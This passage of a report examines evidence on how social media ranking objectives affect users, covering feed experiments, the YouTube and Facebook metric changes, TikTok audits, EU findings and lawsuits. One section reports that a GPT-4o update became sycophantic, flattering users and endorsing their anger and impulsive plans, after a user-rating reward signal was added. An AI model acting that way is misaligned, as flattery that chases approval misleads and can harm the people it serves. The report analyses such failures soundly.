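The Prosocial Ranking Challenge was much better, but still not large enough to settle the question. The standard error of its wellbeing estimate was 0.019 SD, so the experiment had an 80% chance of detecting an effect of about 0.053 SD. For a single ranking, the effect would have had to be nearly 0.08 SD for the same chance of detection. Stray and colleagues also asked people, in their feeds, whether using the platform that day had made them feel angry, sad or disgusted. This question was closer to the experience of using the feed, but so few people answered that the result is too imprecise to be useful.

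### Why finding no effect does not prove safety

In the Prosocial Ranking Challenge, the five alternative rankings changed users' wellbeing by an estimated −0.003 SD on average compared with the platforms' existing rankings, with a 95% range from about −0.040 to +0.034. An improvement of 0.034 SD is only slightly smaller than the estimated benefit of quitting Instagram, so the experiment can't rule out that the existing rankings lowered these users' wellbeing by nearly as much as quitting Instagram would raise it.

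The experiment also didn't test any ranking designed to make people happier. Stray and colleagues describe four of the five rankings as attempts to reduce polarisation and the fifth as an attempt to improve people's knowledge of the news. The five may not have included the best available alternative for wellbeing, so their failure to improve it is weak evidence that the existing objectives were harmless.

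A company that wants to claim a new ranking is safe should decide beforehand how much harm would be too much, then check whether the data rule out that much harm. With a limit of 0.05 SD, the five rankings together would have passed, because the worst plausible effect on wellbeing was a loss of 0.040 SD. Add News alone would have failed, because its range of plausible effects extended to a loss of about 0.07 SD. That failure would mean the experiment was too small to rule out harm above the limit, not that Add News made people unhappy. An average can also hide serious harm to a few users, even when the range around it is narrow.

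### What the experiments leave out

The browser extension couldn't change feeds on phones, where most people use social media. Participants spent only about 8.5 minutes a day on the three sites in their desktop browsers, while quitting Facebook removed 37 minutes a day on phones. If half of someone's scrolling is on a phone and the effect of a new ranking is proportional to how much of it they see, a true effect of 0.05 SD would appear as 0.025. Detecting it would take about 25,000 people per group instead of 6,300. Including phones would probably make the estimated effects larger, whether good or bad.

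These experiments also provide no direct evidence about children, because the participants were adults. The result for women aged 18 to 24 on Instagram gives some reason to expect larger effects on teenage girls, who also report more bad experiences than older users. But teenagers have different friends, habits and favourite apps, so nobody can calculate the effect on a 14-year-old from the effect on a 22-year-old.

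People who write posts had no reason to adapt to the new rankings, since only a few thousand users saw them. Stray and colleagues expect that if a whole platform rewarded constructive posts, politicians and journalists would write more of them, increasing the benefits. But they might also learn to score well without being constructive. For example, the team had planned to reward nuance but dropped the idea after finding that the nuance score mostly measured a comment's length. A platform that used this score would have given people good reason to write longer comments, even if they were no more thoughtful.

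Friends influence one another as well. Stray and colleagues cite evidence that less polarised people share less polarising material, so changing everyone's feed should have more effect than changing a few. Experiments in which people quit alone may understate the benefit of friends quitting together, because someone who leaves alone may miss out on their friends' plans. But friends who all leave may also lose touch, which would reduce the benefit.

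Years of exposure are the hardest thing for an experiment to reproduce. The longest deactivation experiment lasted six weeks, and the Prosocial Ranking Challenge surveyed people at most about four and a half months after their feeds changed. Over years, the effects of a new feed might fade as people get used to it, or grow as they follow different accounts, form different habits and make different friends.

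A platform could fill many of these gaps, because it can change feeds on every device and keep a holdout for years. To measure effects between friends, it would have to assign whole groups of friends to the same ranking, which requires more people because friends' answers tend to be alike. With groups of 50 and a correlation of 0.02 between answers within a group, the required number of people roughly doubles. Detecting an effect of 0.05 SD would then take about 12,400 people on each ranking, which is fewer than took part in the Facebook deactivation experiment.

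## Objectives that companies changed, and why

Companies rarely have evidence from a wellbeing experiment when they change an objective. In a few cases, we can piece together the evidence they did have from their announcements and from internal documents that staff leaked to reporters.

### YouTube: clicks, watch time and surveys

Before 2012, YouTube designed its search results and suggested videos to get views, and a click was enough to count as a view. A 2021 YouTube post by Cristos Goodrow, an engineer who had worked on its recommendations for over a decade, gives an example of the problem. Someone looking for highlights of a Wimbledon match might click on several videos of fans talking before finding any tennis, and each click would have counted as a view. The company says it learned in 2011 that people often didn't watch the videos they clicked on.

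In 2012 YouTube began to favour videos that increased the total time a viewer spent on the site, including time on whatever they watched next. Views immediately fell by 20%. When YouTube announced the change, it reported that watch time had risen at once and kept rising. According to Business Insider's *The 'terrifying' moment in 2012 when YouTube changed its entire philosophy*, the company said watch time kept growing by 50% a year.

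These figures show that the change worked as intended, but watch time was the new objective, so its growth can't show that viewers were better off. The 2012 announcement described more viewing as a signal that people were "happier with the content they've found". It also gave commercial reasons. The average household still watched several hours of television a day, and more viewing on YouTube meant more revenue for video creators.

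The evidence against watch time was less formal. Goodrow wrote that he had sometimes stayed up late watching random videos when he could have been learning a language. YouTube responded by measuring "valued watchtime". It asks a sample of viewers to rate a video from one to five stars, and counts the time as valued only if they give four or five. Suppose people watch two videos for 20 minutes each, but 80% of viewers would rate the first highly and only 30% the second. The videos have the same watch time, but average 16 and 6 minutes of valued watch time. A model predicts ratings for viewers who didn't answer the survey, and YouTube checks its predictions against real answers kept out of the training data. Cunningham and colleagues cite a 2019 paper that describes YouTube using these predictions to rank videos, so it had made the change by then.

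YouTube has given no figures for its effect comparable to those for 2012. Goodrow accepts that satisfaction is not enough, because some viewers are very satisfied with videos claiming that the Earth is flat. Ratings by human evaluators can therefore override the other signals. In 2019 YouTube began to demote "borderline" videos, which come close to breaking its rules, and Americans then watched 70% less of them through recommendations from channels they didn't subscribe to. In an interview reported by Tubefilter (2021), Goodrow ranked satisfaction second only to responsibility. In 2025 Todd Beaupré of YouTube described satisfaction as an attempt to learn how viewers feel as well as what they do. YouTube has kept the old signals each time it added a new one, and Search Engine Journal reports that clicks and watch time remain important.

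### Facebook's "meaningful social interactions"

In January 2018 Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, announced that he was changing his product teams' goal from "helping you find relevant content" to "helping you have more meaningful social interactions", as quoted in Columbia Journalism Review. He cited research suggesting that passive viewing, especially of video, was worse for people's wellbeing than interacting with others. He expected the change to reduce the time people spent on Facebook.

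The company also had a reason it didn't advertise. Comments, likes and reshares had declined throughout 2017, according to leaked documents reported in *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* (Hagey and Horwitz, 2021). People had been writing fewer posts of their own for years, and staff feared that users might eventually leave. A data scientist later wrote that the teams "never really figured out why metrics declined". An employee said in a training video that "people will probably leave the app if it's bad for them", which linked users' well-being to the company's fear of losing them.

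Facebook then measured interactions with a points system, known internally as MSI:

| Action | Points |
|---|---|
| Like | 1 |
| Emoji reaction, reshare without text, reply to an invitation | 5 |
| Significant comment, message, reshare or RSVP | 30 |

Multipliers adjusted the points according to whether the people involved were friends, members of the same group or strangers. Without the multipliers, a baby photo with 100 likes and two long congratulatory comments earns 160 points. A post that starts an argument, with 20 likes, 10 angry reactions and eight long hostile comments, earns 310. The points were meant to measure interactions that mean something to the people in them, but they mostly reflected effort, and writing a furious comment takes effort too. Messick would have called the hostile comments' effect on the score construct-irrelevant variance.

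Tests in August 2018 went much as Zuckerberg had predicted. People spent less time on Facebook, the fall in comments slowed, and the number of daily users mostly improved. Users found posts from close friends more meaningful than those from distant acquaintances. But when data scientists repeatedly surveyed users that summer, many said the quality of their feeds had fallen.

The 100,000-person survey is the most direct test of the reason Zuckerberg gave in public. It found no difference in general wellbeing between users of the new ranking and a six-month holdout. The survey was large enough that it would almost certainly have detected an average benefit as big as that of quitting Facebook (0.06 SD). Facebook had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 0.018 SD if half of those surveyed were in the holdout, or about 0.03 SD if only a tenth were. Cunningham and colleagues add that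 large samples gave barely significant or non-significant results even on whether the feed showed users the people who mattered to them, which was close to the purpose of the change.

The survey couldn't measure everything the new objective did, because people in the holdout could see posts from publishers who had adapted to it. Jonah Peretti, the head of BuzzFeed, emailed Facebook in the autumn of 2018 that his staff felt "pressure to make bad content or underperform". One of their successful posts, a list of things that "almost all white people are guilty of saying", drew 16,000 comments, many from people arguing about race. In Poland, one party's social media team estimated that the change had led it to increase the share of its posts that were negative from half to 80%.

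Peretti had an interest in complaining, since BuzzFeed's traffic had dropped 13%. The Polish account is more persuasive because the party was admitting something unflattering. Hagey and Horwitz also cite a 43% rise in insults and threats on Spanish political pages. The rise followed clashes over Catalan independence, which could explain much of it.

### Warnings and partial repairs

Facebook's own researchers reached similar conclusions, writing that misinformation and violent content were "inordinately prevalent among reshares". *Facebook Executives Shut Down Efforts to Make the Site Less Divisive* (Horwitz and Seetharaman, 2020) had already reported that a team told senior executives the algorithms were driving people apart, and that the company largely shelved the research.

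The researchers came to focus on "downstream MSI", a term that raised a post's score if the model predicted that people further along a chain of reshares would comment on it or share it again. Reducing the term for political and health posts cut the spread of false content in early tests, and Facebook made that change in spring 2020. Anna Stepanov, who led a team working on the problem, proposed extending the change. In her notes of the meeting that April, she recorded Zuckerberg's position as "We wouldn't launch if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact."

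This rule used MSI to judge fixes to MSI itself. If hostile comments inflate MSI, any fix that removes them will lower MSI, even if meaningful interactions stay the same. In an undated plan for reducing reshares, Facebook staff likewise listed MSI, sessions (visits to the app) and misinformation among the results they would check.

Another fault made the company's demotions less effective than staff believed. In 2019 a data scientist discovered that post scores had no upper limit. An average post scored in the hundreds, but a few reached a billion. Facebook often demoted a bad post by halving its score, and a post cut from a billion to half a billion still ranked at the top of the feed.

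### The angry reaction

*Five points for anger, one for a 'like'* (Merrill and Oremus, 2021), which reported that discovery, also traces how Facebook changed the weight of a single signal. In 2017 the company gave all five of its new emoji reactions the same weight, on the theory that choosing one took more effort than a like and showed a stronger feeling. Nieman Lab (2021) notes that Facebook had introduced the reactions because people were talking to each other less on the site.

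| When | Weight of an angry reaction, in likes |
|---|---|
| 2017 | 5 |
| 2018 | 4 |
| 2020 | 1.5 |
| From September 2020 | 0 |

The theory didn't account for why people tap the angry face. Zuckerberg once told users they could use it to show that they disliked a post, although the formula would then show them more posts like that one. An employee warned early on that favouring controversial posts might let in more spam and abuse. By 2019 data scientists had confirmed that angry reactions were much more frequent on misinformation, toxic posts and low-quality news.

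Staff proposed lower weights twice that year, and the company rejected both proposals. One employee explained afterwards that "the voice of caution won out by not trying to distinguish different reaction types". Treating anger and love alike seemed neutral, even though each counted as four likes. Facebook did not act until 2020, when further research found that people consistently disliked receiving angry reactions to their own posts.

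After the company set the angry reaction's weight to zero, its data scientists found that users saw less misinformation, disturbing content and graphic violence, and were as active as before. Activity was unlikely to fall much because angry reactions were relatively rare. Users clicked the angry face 429 million times a week, compared with 11 billion loves and 63 billion likes. Even at five likes per reaction, angry reactions would have supplied under 2% of the points from those three signals. But they were concentrated on the worst posts, so ignoring them still brought a large benefit.

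Mike Masnick's site Techdirt objected to the newspaper's framing in *Let Me Rewrite That For You*. In its version, engineers had to give new signals some weight and reasonably gave more to stronger emotions. That is a fair account of 2017, but it doesn't explain why the weight stayed at four for a year after the company's own data had shown the problem.

### Political posts and Meta's reply

In August 2021, Facebook's *Political Content in Feeds* announced that tests would put "less emphasis" on how likely someone was to comment on a political post or share it. Axios' *Scoop* reported that survey answers and similar feedback would count for more. According to a Wall Street Journal investigation quoted in Techdirt's *Incredibly, Facebook Is Still Figuring Out That Content Moderation At Scale Is Impossible*, the company went further than it had announced and stopped using these predictions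 to raise political posts in the feed at all. People used Facebook less, and this time executives accepted the decline.

Late that year Zuckerberg and the board went further and told staff to demote posts on "sensitive" topics as much as possible. Posts from established news publishers then lost more views than posts from sources that users trusted less. Complaints about misinformation rose, and donations through Facebook's fundraisers fell. An internal presentation had warned that most users wanted at least as much political content as they were getting and objected mainly to divisiveness and misinformation. In the Twitter audit by Milli and colleagues, users were similarly content with political tweets in general but not with the ones the algorithm chose.

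Zuckerberg ended the broad demotion by the end of June 2022, according to the Washington Examiner's *Facebook muted political content despite ‘high and inefficient’ costs*. Meta's spokeswoman Dani Lever told The Washington Times (2023) that people had wanted less politics overall and that the company had tested ways to show them less. In January 2025 Meta also ended its fact-checking programme and lifted restrictions on speech. *Social-Media Giants Retreat on Policing Speech* (Corse, Bobrowsky and Horwitz, 2025) links that decision to Donald Trump's election rather than to any new finding about users.

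Facebook's fullest defence of the 2018 objective is *Our Position on Polarization and Elections*, a memo it sent to staff in autumn 2021, just before Frances Haugen, who had leaked the documents, appeared on television. In it, Facebook argues that polarisation in the United States began decades before social media and has fallen in some countries where social media is popular. It says research on wellbeing drove the 2018 change, and concedes that the change made people more likely to see posts from a "rogue uncle" with extreme views.

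The argument about polarisation is a sound reply to the charge that Facebook is the chief cause of division in society, but staff had made the narrower claim that the formula gave publishers and parties a reason to post angrier material. The wellbeing research doesn't settle that claim either, because it concerned contact with friends and family, while the points system also rewarded arguments between strangers. Lars Backstrom, a vice president of engineering, came closer to answering the staff when he said that people will exploit any optimisation and that a team works to limit the damage.

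### A model of what is "bad for the world"

Facebook also tried to add a measure of harm to its ranking. *Facebook Struggles to Balance Civility and Growth* (Roose, Isaac and Frenkel, 2020) describes how the company asked users whether particular posts were good or bad for the world. The posts that reached the most people were more likely to be rated bad for the world. A team trained a model to predict these ratings and demoted the posts it predicted users would rate as bad.

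The first version reduced the amount of objectionable content people saw, but they also opened Facebook less often. The team wrote that the results "were good except that it led to a decrease in sessions", and tried again. The second version, which Facebook approved, demoted more posts, but less strongly. It left more objectionable content in the feed than the first, but didn't reduce sessions or time spent.

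The effect of such a rule is easier to see with invented numbers:

| Strength of demotion | Fall in views of bad posts | Change in sessions |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | 5% | 0 |
| Medium | 12% | −0.1% |
| Strong | 20% | −0.3% |

If a launch must not reduce sessions, only the weak version passes, and this would be true even if the strong version removed every bad post on the site. Under this rule, the survey can only help choose among versions that don't reduce sessions. A company could instead decide how many sessions it would give up for a given reduction in harm. If it would give up 0.02% of sessions for each 1% fall in views of bad posts, the medium version is the best of the three.

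A rule against any fall in sessions also gets stricter as tests get bigger. A test on a million people might miss a fall of 0.1% that a test on a hundred million would detect, so the same change could pass at a small company and fail at a large one. And a fall in sessions, like the fall in use when the browser extension hid toxic posts, can't show whether users lost anything.

Facebook's spokesman Joe Osborne replied that the company never makes a change to the feed "solely" because of its effect on time spent, and that the employees who spoke to the newspaper had no power to decide. His first point is compatible with what happened, since a company can reject a change because of one measure even if it also considers others. The experiment also has a limitation, because users were judging harm to the world. They might have enjoyed reading a post that they called bad for the world, so their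 answers are only indirect evidence of harm to the users themselves.

### User ratings in a chat assistant

In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, the model that then powered ChatGPT, because the updated model was sycophantic, flattering people and endorsing their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company trains a model by scoring its answers on several reward signals and making high-scoring answers more likely. The signals and their relative weights determine how the model behaves, much as the weights in a feed determine which posts people see.

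The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and changed how the model used memory and recent information. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it alone, but the company believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. Suppose that signal scores a flattering answer 2 points below a frank one, and that each of three changes shifts the gap by 0.8 in favour of flattery. Any one change would leave the frank answer 1.2 points ahead, but all three together would put the flattering answer ahead by 0.4.

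Before OpenAI launched the update, automated evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried it liked it. Some expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off, but they were more worried about its tone than about flattery. OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy, even though staff had discussed the risk for some time. The company relied on the users' ratings and launched the update, a decision it later described as "the wrong call". Interconnects, a newsletter about AI research, is somewhat sympathetic, because it is very hard to pin down what is wrong with an odd model, and relying on testers' impressions feels risky.

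OpenAI finished releasing the update on Friday 25 April. By Sunday it could see from early use and feedback that something was wrong, and that night it changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. It has since published no measurements comparing the two versions, so outsiders can't tell how much more flattering the withdrawn version was or how it affected users.

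OpenAI's explanation changed slightly within days. Its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, said the company had focused too much on short-term feedback and promised to weight long-term satisfaction heavily. The second account put more emphasis on the combination of changes and called this an early assessment. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* more firmly attributes the problem to the ratings, saying the system learned to please customers immediately instead of helping them. That may be right, but OpenAI didn't report retraining the model without the ratings, which would have tested this explanation.

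OpenAI also promised to block launches over behaviour problems, even based on testers' impressions and even when user tests look good. Facebook applied the opposite rule to its "bad for the world" model. The promise about long-term satisfaction is harder to keep. In *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI*, Denton, Davani and colleagues (2026) argue that ratings of a conversation readily capture relief and validation but reveal little about whether someone is becoming dependent or losing skills. They survey existing research and don't test a new objective, but platforms already face the same difficulty with retention.

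### What prompted each change

| Change | What counted against the old objective | Time from first known warning to change |
|---|---|---|
| YouTube adopts watch time, 2012 | People abandoned videos they had clicked on | About a year |
| Facebook adopts MSI, 2018 | Falling comments and posts, and research on passive viewing | About a year |
| Facebook stops counting angry reactions, 2020 | Staff warnings, links with misinformation, and users' dislike of receiving them | Up to three years |
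| Facebook drops predicted comments and shares for politics, 2021 | Staff research, user surveys, and criticism after the Capitol riot of January 2021 | Over two years |
| OpenAI withdraws the GPT-4o update, 2025 | Testers' unease, then users' reactions | Days |

The companies moved fastest when the old objective threatened their own goals or the remedy was easy. YouTube changed its objective to get more viewing, and Facebook changed its objective to get more comments. OpenAI could restore an earlier version that worked, and anyone could recognise the flattery by reading a few answers. Facebook's staff had much more evidence about angry reactions than OpenAI's testers had about flattery, but the staff were asking executives to change a measure that the company used to judge its success.

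Press coverage influenced these changes less than the amount of it would suggest. Facebook had stopped counting angry reactions 13 months before Merrill and Oremus reported on them, and it announced the change to political ranking shortly before Hagey and Horwitz published. General criticism after the riot probably contributed to the change to political ranking, since executives then accepted a drop in use that Zuckerberg had been unwilling to risk in 2020.

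These histories are much weaker evidence about what each change did to users. In September 2020 Facebook also raised the weights of "love" and "sad" and stopped counting one-character comments, so ignoring anger may not explain all of the improvement in people's feeds. Companies also choose which results to publish. Goodrow's 2021 post says that watch time rose by 0.5% in the two and a half months after YouTube demoted tabloid-style videos. It omits the 0.5% fall in the first three weeks that he had described for John Doerr's book, apparently about the same case.

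Leaked documents have the opposite bias, because a whistleblower and then reporters chose them for showing that something was wrong. The warning about angry reactions is famous because it proved correct. Employees of a large company probably also predict many harms that never occur, and nobody leaks those memos. Facebook's executives were reckless to wait three years if half of such warnings came true, but if only one in fifty did, it was reasonable to ask for more data in 2017, though they had that data by 2019.

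## Evidence from audits, courts and regulators

People outside a company usually can't see the formula that ranks its feed. Researchers can test how the feed responds to behaviour they control, while courts and regulators can make the company hand over documents. Researchers, courts and regulators each ask different questions about harm and accept different kinds of proof.

### What scripted accounts can show

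In an automated audit, researchers create accounts, give each one a script to follow, and compare the resulting feeds. *Seeking Help, Facing Harm* (Jamie, Ghasemian and Hosseinmardi, 2026) used 30 new accounts to study how TikTok recommends videos about mental health. On 1 January 2026, half the accounts searched for expressions of distress, such as "I feel depressed and lonely", and half searched for phrases such as "depression help".

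Each account then scrolled through 40 recommended videos a day for a week, while a language model classified each video as about mental health or not. Some accounts watched mental health videos for an extra 25 seconds and skipped the rest, some did the reverse, and some watched everything for about seven seconds. No account liked a video or followed anyone, so the three groups differed only in viewing time.

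| What the account did | Share of feed about mental health | Videos a day |
|---|---|---|
| Watched mental health videos for longer | About 45% | 18 |
| Watched everything for about 7 seconds | 16–20% | 6–8 |
| Skipped mental health videos | 11–13% | 4–5 |

The opening search made little difference to these totals, but it affected the kind of video accounts received. Among accounts that kept watching, those that had searched for help got more supportive videos than potentially harmful ones, while those that had expressed distress got more potentially harmful videos than supportive ones. Every group received some potentially harmful videos.

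Because Jamie and colleagues decided how each account behaved, this is good evidence that watching such videos for longer leads TikTok to recommend more of them. It is weaker evidence for their claim that a single search leaves "a lasting footprint". Every account began with a search about mental health, so we don't know how many of these videos TikTok would have shown to a new account that hadn't searched for anything.

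The amount of harmful material is also uncertain. Jamie and colleagues compared the software's labels with one person's labels for 100 videos, using the F1 score, which is 100% if the software misses nothing and wrongly flags nothing. The software scored 77% for recognising mental health videos and 65% for recognising potentially harmful ones. These errors matter less for comparing groups if the software makes them at similar rates in each group.

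An audit can show which behaviour changes a feed without showing what the feed's objective is. Suppose one company ranks videos by predicted viewing time, and another ranks them by the predicted chance that a user will say a video was worth their time, based partly on what the user has watched before. On both apps, an account that watches diet videos will get more diet videos. The two objectives differ over videos that people watch to the end and then regret, which is hard to test with scripted accounts because they can't feel regret.

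The main weakness of scripted accounts is that they don't behave like people. Jamie and colleagues' software needed about seven seconds to assess each video, so even the accounts avoiding mental health videos watched seven seconds of ones that a person might have left after one second. The accounts in the 45% group skipped everything except mental health videos, which few people would do. Their feeds show how far TikTok's recommendations can narrow, but can't be used to estimate how narrow a typical user's feed is.

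Audit results also go out of date. *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok* (2025) reran earlier audits and got significantly different findings. TikTok changed so often that the researchers had to modify their code during the project. Audits of children's feeds have also produced conflicting results. *Towards an Automated Framework to Audit Youth Safety on TikTok* (2025) cites a comparison of three platforms in which accounts registered as 13-year-olds encountered harmful content sooner and more often than accounts registered as older users. Jamie and colleagues cite another audit from the same year in which young and adult TikTok accounts encountered harmful content at nearly the same rate.

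### Records that users donate

Researchers can avoid the artificial behaviour of scripts by asking people for their own viewing histories. European privacy law gives people the right to obtain their data from a company. *Studying Behavioral Addiction by Combining Surveys and Digital Traces* (2025) surveyed 1,590 TikTok users, then invited them to use this right and donate their data. The survey classified 27% of the users as highly likely to be addicted.

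The histories covered only the last 180 days. They listed each video's address and start time but not how long the person watched, so the team had to infer viewing time. If the next video started 40 seconds later, the person may have watched for all 40 seconds, or watched for ten and then looked away.

Details of some videos can also be missing. For *Counting How the Seconds Count* (2025), researchers could retrieve details of about 70% of the videos in each participant's history. If harmful videos are more likely than others to have been taken down, they will be overrepresented among the missing ones.

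Donated viewing histories are better than scripted accounts for finding out what people actually see, but worse for finding out why. A person may have watched sad videos because the feed kept offering them, or because she was already sad and kept choosing them. Her history also can't show what the feed would have recommended under a different objective.

### What European law requires

The European Union's Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to look for harm themselves. *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?* (Isola, 2026) explains the two main duties. Under Article 34, a company must assess the risks its service creates, including how the design of its recommender system affects those risks. Under Article 35, it must respond with reasonable, proportionate and effective measures.

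Under the Act, a company can therefore break the law by failing to investigate a risk properly, even if nobody has proved that the risk led to harm. This largely deals with Robert Linn's worry that test makers would neglect consequences.

Isola's reading of TikTok's 2025 risk report shows how an assessment can go wrong. TikTok accepted that repeatedly watching similar videos might harm people's wellbeing even if every video followed TikTok's rules. Its main safeguard is a set of "dispersion" models designed to avoid recommending a run of videos on the same sensitive theme. After accounting for its safeguards, TikTok rated the remaining risk "Medium".

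TikTok supported this rating with figures on videos it had removed for breaking its rules on suicide, self-harm and dangerous challenges. But the dispersion models deal with videos that break no rules, so removal figures don't measure whether the models work. Someone might still see five videos in a row about loneliness, all within TikTok's rules. Isola adds that TikTok measured its user controls by how many people adopted them, not by their effect.

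### The Commission's findings on TikTok and Meta

The European Commission, which enforces the Act against the largest platforms, began investigating TikTok in February 2024. It has since published two sets of preliminary findings about the design of TikTok's feed.

The first set of preliminary findings, published on 6 February in the European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach* (2026), concerns infinite scroll, autoplay, push notifications and personalised recommendations. The Commission says TikTok disregarded signs of compulsive use, such as how long minors spent on the app at night and how often people opened it. It also says users can easily dismiss TikTok's time limits. It wants TikTok to introduce effective breaks, phase out infinite scroll and adapt its recommender.

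At the European Commission's *Midday press briefing from 06/02/2026* (2026), a spokesperson said that 7% of children aged 12 to 15 spent four to five hours a day on TikTok. This figure gives a company good reason to investigate, though it doesn't show that TikTok harmed these children or that its ranking kept them on the app. The Commission's complaint is that TikTok disregarded evidence of this kind.

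The second set of preliminary findings, in the European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's 'For You' feed in breach*, followed on 6 November 2026. It concerns "rabbit holes", in which someone who watches videos about sadness or body image gets more and more of them. Society for Computers & Law's *TikTok's 'For You' feed under scrutiny* reports that, in the Commission's view, TikTok's algorithm gives more weight to viewing time than to users' explicit requests to see less of something.

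For example, suppose a recommender adds 0.02 to a video's score for each second it predicts the user will watch, and subtracts 0.3 if the user has tapped "not interested" on a similar video. A woman recovering from an eating disorder has rejected diet videos but still tends to watch them for 30 seconds, so a new one scores 0.6 − 0.3 = 0.3. A cooking video she is predicted to watch for ten seconds scores 0.2, so the diet video ranks above it.

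The Commission suggests that TikTok rely more on explicit preferences, disable viewing time as a signal, make its controls easier to use and test the algorithm regularly. In the example, disabling viewing time would put the cooking video first, but so would raising the penalty from 0.3 to above 0.4. The evidence that viewing time can override a request therefore does not by itself show that TikTok must stop using it altogether.

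The audit by Kaplan and colleagues partly supports the Commission's account. In some trials, though not most, topics that accounts had rejected with "Not interested" came back once the accounts watched them again. The Commission may have stronger evidence, because it could examine TikTok's internal data and documents as well as published research. Its public summaries don't include enough of that evidence for outsiders to check its account.

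The Commission's February findings are preliminary, meaning that it has set out its case but not decided it. According to IT-Online's *European Commission calls out TikTok's 'addictive' algorithm* (2026), TikTok may now inspect the Commission's files and reply in writing, while the Commission consults a board of national regulators. If the Commission confirms its view, it can fine TikTok up to 6% of the company's worldwide annual turnover. It had apparently made no final decision by early November.

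TikTok rejects both sets of findings. Computer Weekly's *European Commission TikToks addictive design breaches EU law* quotes TikTok calling the February findings "categorically false and entirely meritless". Cybernews' *EU finds TikTok's recommendation algorithm in breach of DSA* reports that in November TikTok called the Commission's statements "fundamentally inaccurate" and said that it gives users direct control over what they see. TikTok may present evidence for this in its formal reply, but outsiders can't learn from a general denial how much weight its formula gives to viewing time.

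The European Commission reached a similar preliminary view of Facebook and Instagram on 10 July. Its *Commission preliminarily finds the addictive design of Instagram and Facebook in breach* (2026) says Meta should switch off autoplay and infinite scroll by default and make its recommender "less engagement-oriented". The Commission is still investigating rabbit holes on both services. Verfassungsblog's *Press-Release Governance* (2026) calls the legal basis for the July findings contestable, so Meta may have a real chance of defeating them.

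### Juries and company documents

On 25 March 2026, a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube liable for harm to a 20-year-old woman whom the court identified as Kaley. She had used social media since childhood, and she blamed her addiction to it for making her existing psychological problems worse.

The jury had to decide whether the companies were negligent and whether their negligence was a substantial factor in the harm. In California, a substantial factor must be more than trivial but need not be the only cause. *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports that jurors awarded Kaley $3 million in damages and recommended another $3 million to punish the companies. Meta replied that teenagers' mental health is "profoundly complex and cannot be linked to a single app". That may be true of teenagers in general, but the jury could find that Meta's negligence was a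 substantial factor in Kaley's problems even if they also had other causes.

The judge refused in early June to overturn the verdict or order a new trial, and both companies filed notices of appeal in July. YouTube had argued at trial that it is not a social media platform (AP, 2026). TikTok and Snap, the owner of Snapchat, had settled with Kaley before the trial for undisclosed sums.

The verdict is limited evidence about ranking. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a 1996 federal law, protects companies from liability for what their users post. Kaley's lawyers avoided this protection by focusing on design features such as infinite scroll and autoplay. A jury can therefore find a company negligent without deciding whether a different ranking formula would have prevented the plaintiff's harm.

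A day earlier, in a case brought by the state, a New Mexico jury had found that Meta's platforms harm children's mental health and safety. The jury set a penalty of $375 million. Meta said it would appeal against that verdict too.

In August Meta settled with a large group of states. Jefferson Public Radio's *California's new teen social media law challenged in court* (2026) reports up to $17 billion and 47 states, while Mint's *Meta, Google and TikTok sue California over new law* reports $18 billion and 29 states. The settlement gives under-18s a default limit of two hours a day and lets teenagers choose a feed without an algorithm. According to IBTimes UK's *Google, Meta and TikTok Sue To Block California Law*, part of the money is due only if YouTube and TikTok adopt similar measures and make matching payments, which neither has agreed to do. Companies often settle to avoid the cost and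 risk of a trial, so the agreement is weak evidence about what Meta's feeds did to users.

Lawsuits can also reveal internal research. In late 2025, school districts and state attorneys general filed a brief against Meta, TikTok, Snapchat and YouTube in a federal court in California. AllHipHop's *Meta Execs Called Themselves 'Pushers' Getting Users Hooked, Lawsuit Reveals* reports the claim that Meta had shelved a study in which people felt less anxious and depressed after a week away from Facebook. One employee compared shelving the study to tobacco companies hiding what they knew about cigarettes.

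Meta's spokesman Andy Stone called the filing "deliberately misleading". The reported result is plausible, since the published deactivation experiments also found that people felt slightly better, but participants' expectations could have biased all of these results. Without knowing the study's sample size, effect size and control group, nobody outside Meta can judge how much it would have added to the evidence.

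The brief also quotes YouTube staff, who wrote that encouraging frequent daily use "was not well-aligned" with the company's efforts to improve digital wellbeing. This shows that employees saw a conflict between this objective and those efforts, but not how much users were affected. Lawyers, like whistleblowers, also choose the most damaging documents they can find.

### California's limits on feeds for under-16s

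Legislators can restrict a feed without proving that it harmed anyone in particular. California's law AB 1709, due to take effect on 1 January 2027, bars platforms from giving under-16s autoplay or an "addictive feed". IBTimes UK describes an addictive feed as one that selects or prioritises users' posts using information associated with the user or their device.

Under this definition, whether a feed counts as addictive depends on the data it uses, whatever its objective. The definition would cover a feed that ranked posts by whether a particular 14-year-old would later call them worth her time, because the prediction uses information about her, but if it works as described, it would not cover a feed that showed every child the same ten most argued-over posts. The law could therefore prevent some harm from personalised engagement ranking but also rule out better personalised alternatives.

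Google, Meta and TikTok sued separately over California's law on 4 November 2026. They argue that choosing and arranging posts is speech protected by the First Amendment, and that Section 230 protects them too. Google adds that personalised recommendations help young people find suitable videos. California says it is protecting children and will defend the law. No court had ruled by 6 November. A free-speech ruling for the companies would not show that their feeds are good for teenagers.

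### Why the findings can differ without contradiction

Each of these investigators can be right while appearing to disagree with the others.

| Who investigates | Question | What counts as enough |
|---|---|---|
| An auditor | Does this behaviour change what the feed shows? | A difference between accounts too large to be chance |
| An experimenter | Does the feed change people's average wellbeing? | Usually, a difference that chance alone would produce less than 5% of the time |
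| A civil jury | Did the company's negligence help cause this person's harm? | It is more likely than not |
| The European Commission | Did the company assess the risk properly and take effective measures? | Evidence that its assessment or measures fell short |

Suppose an objective lowers the wellbeing of 1% of users by 2 SD and doesn't affect anyone else. The average loss is 0.02 SD, so an experiment with 5,000 people in each group would have only a 17% chance of detecting it. A jury that heard from one of the affected users could still correctly find that the feed had harmed her, and the Commission could correctly find that the company had never checked whether such users existed.

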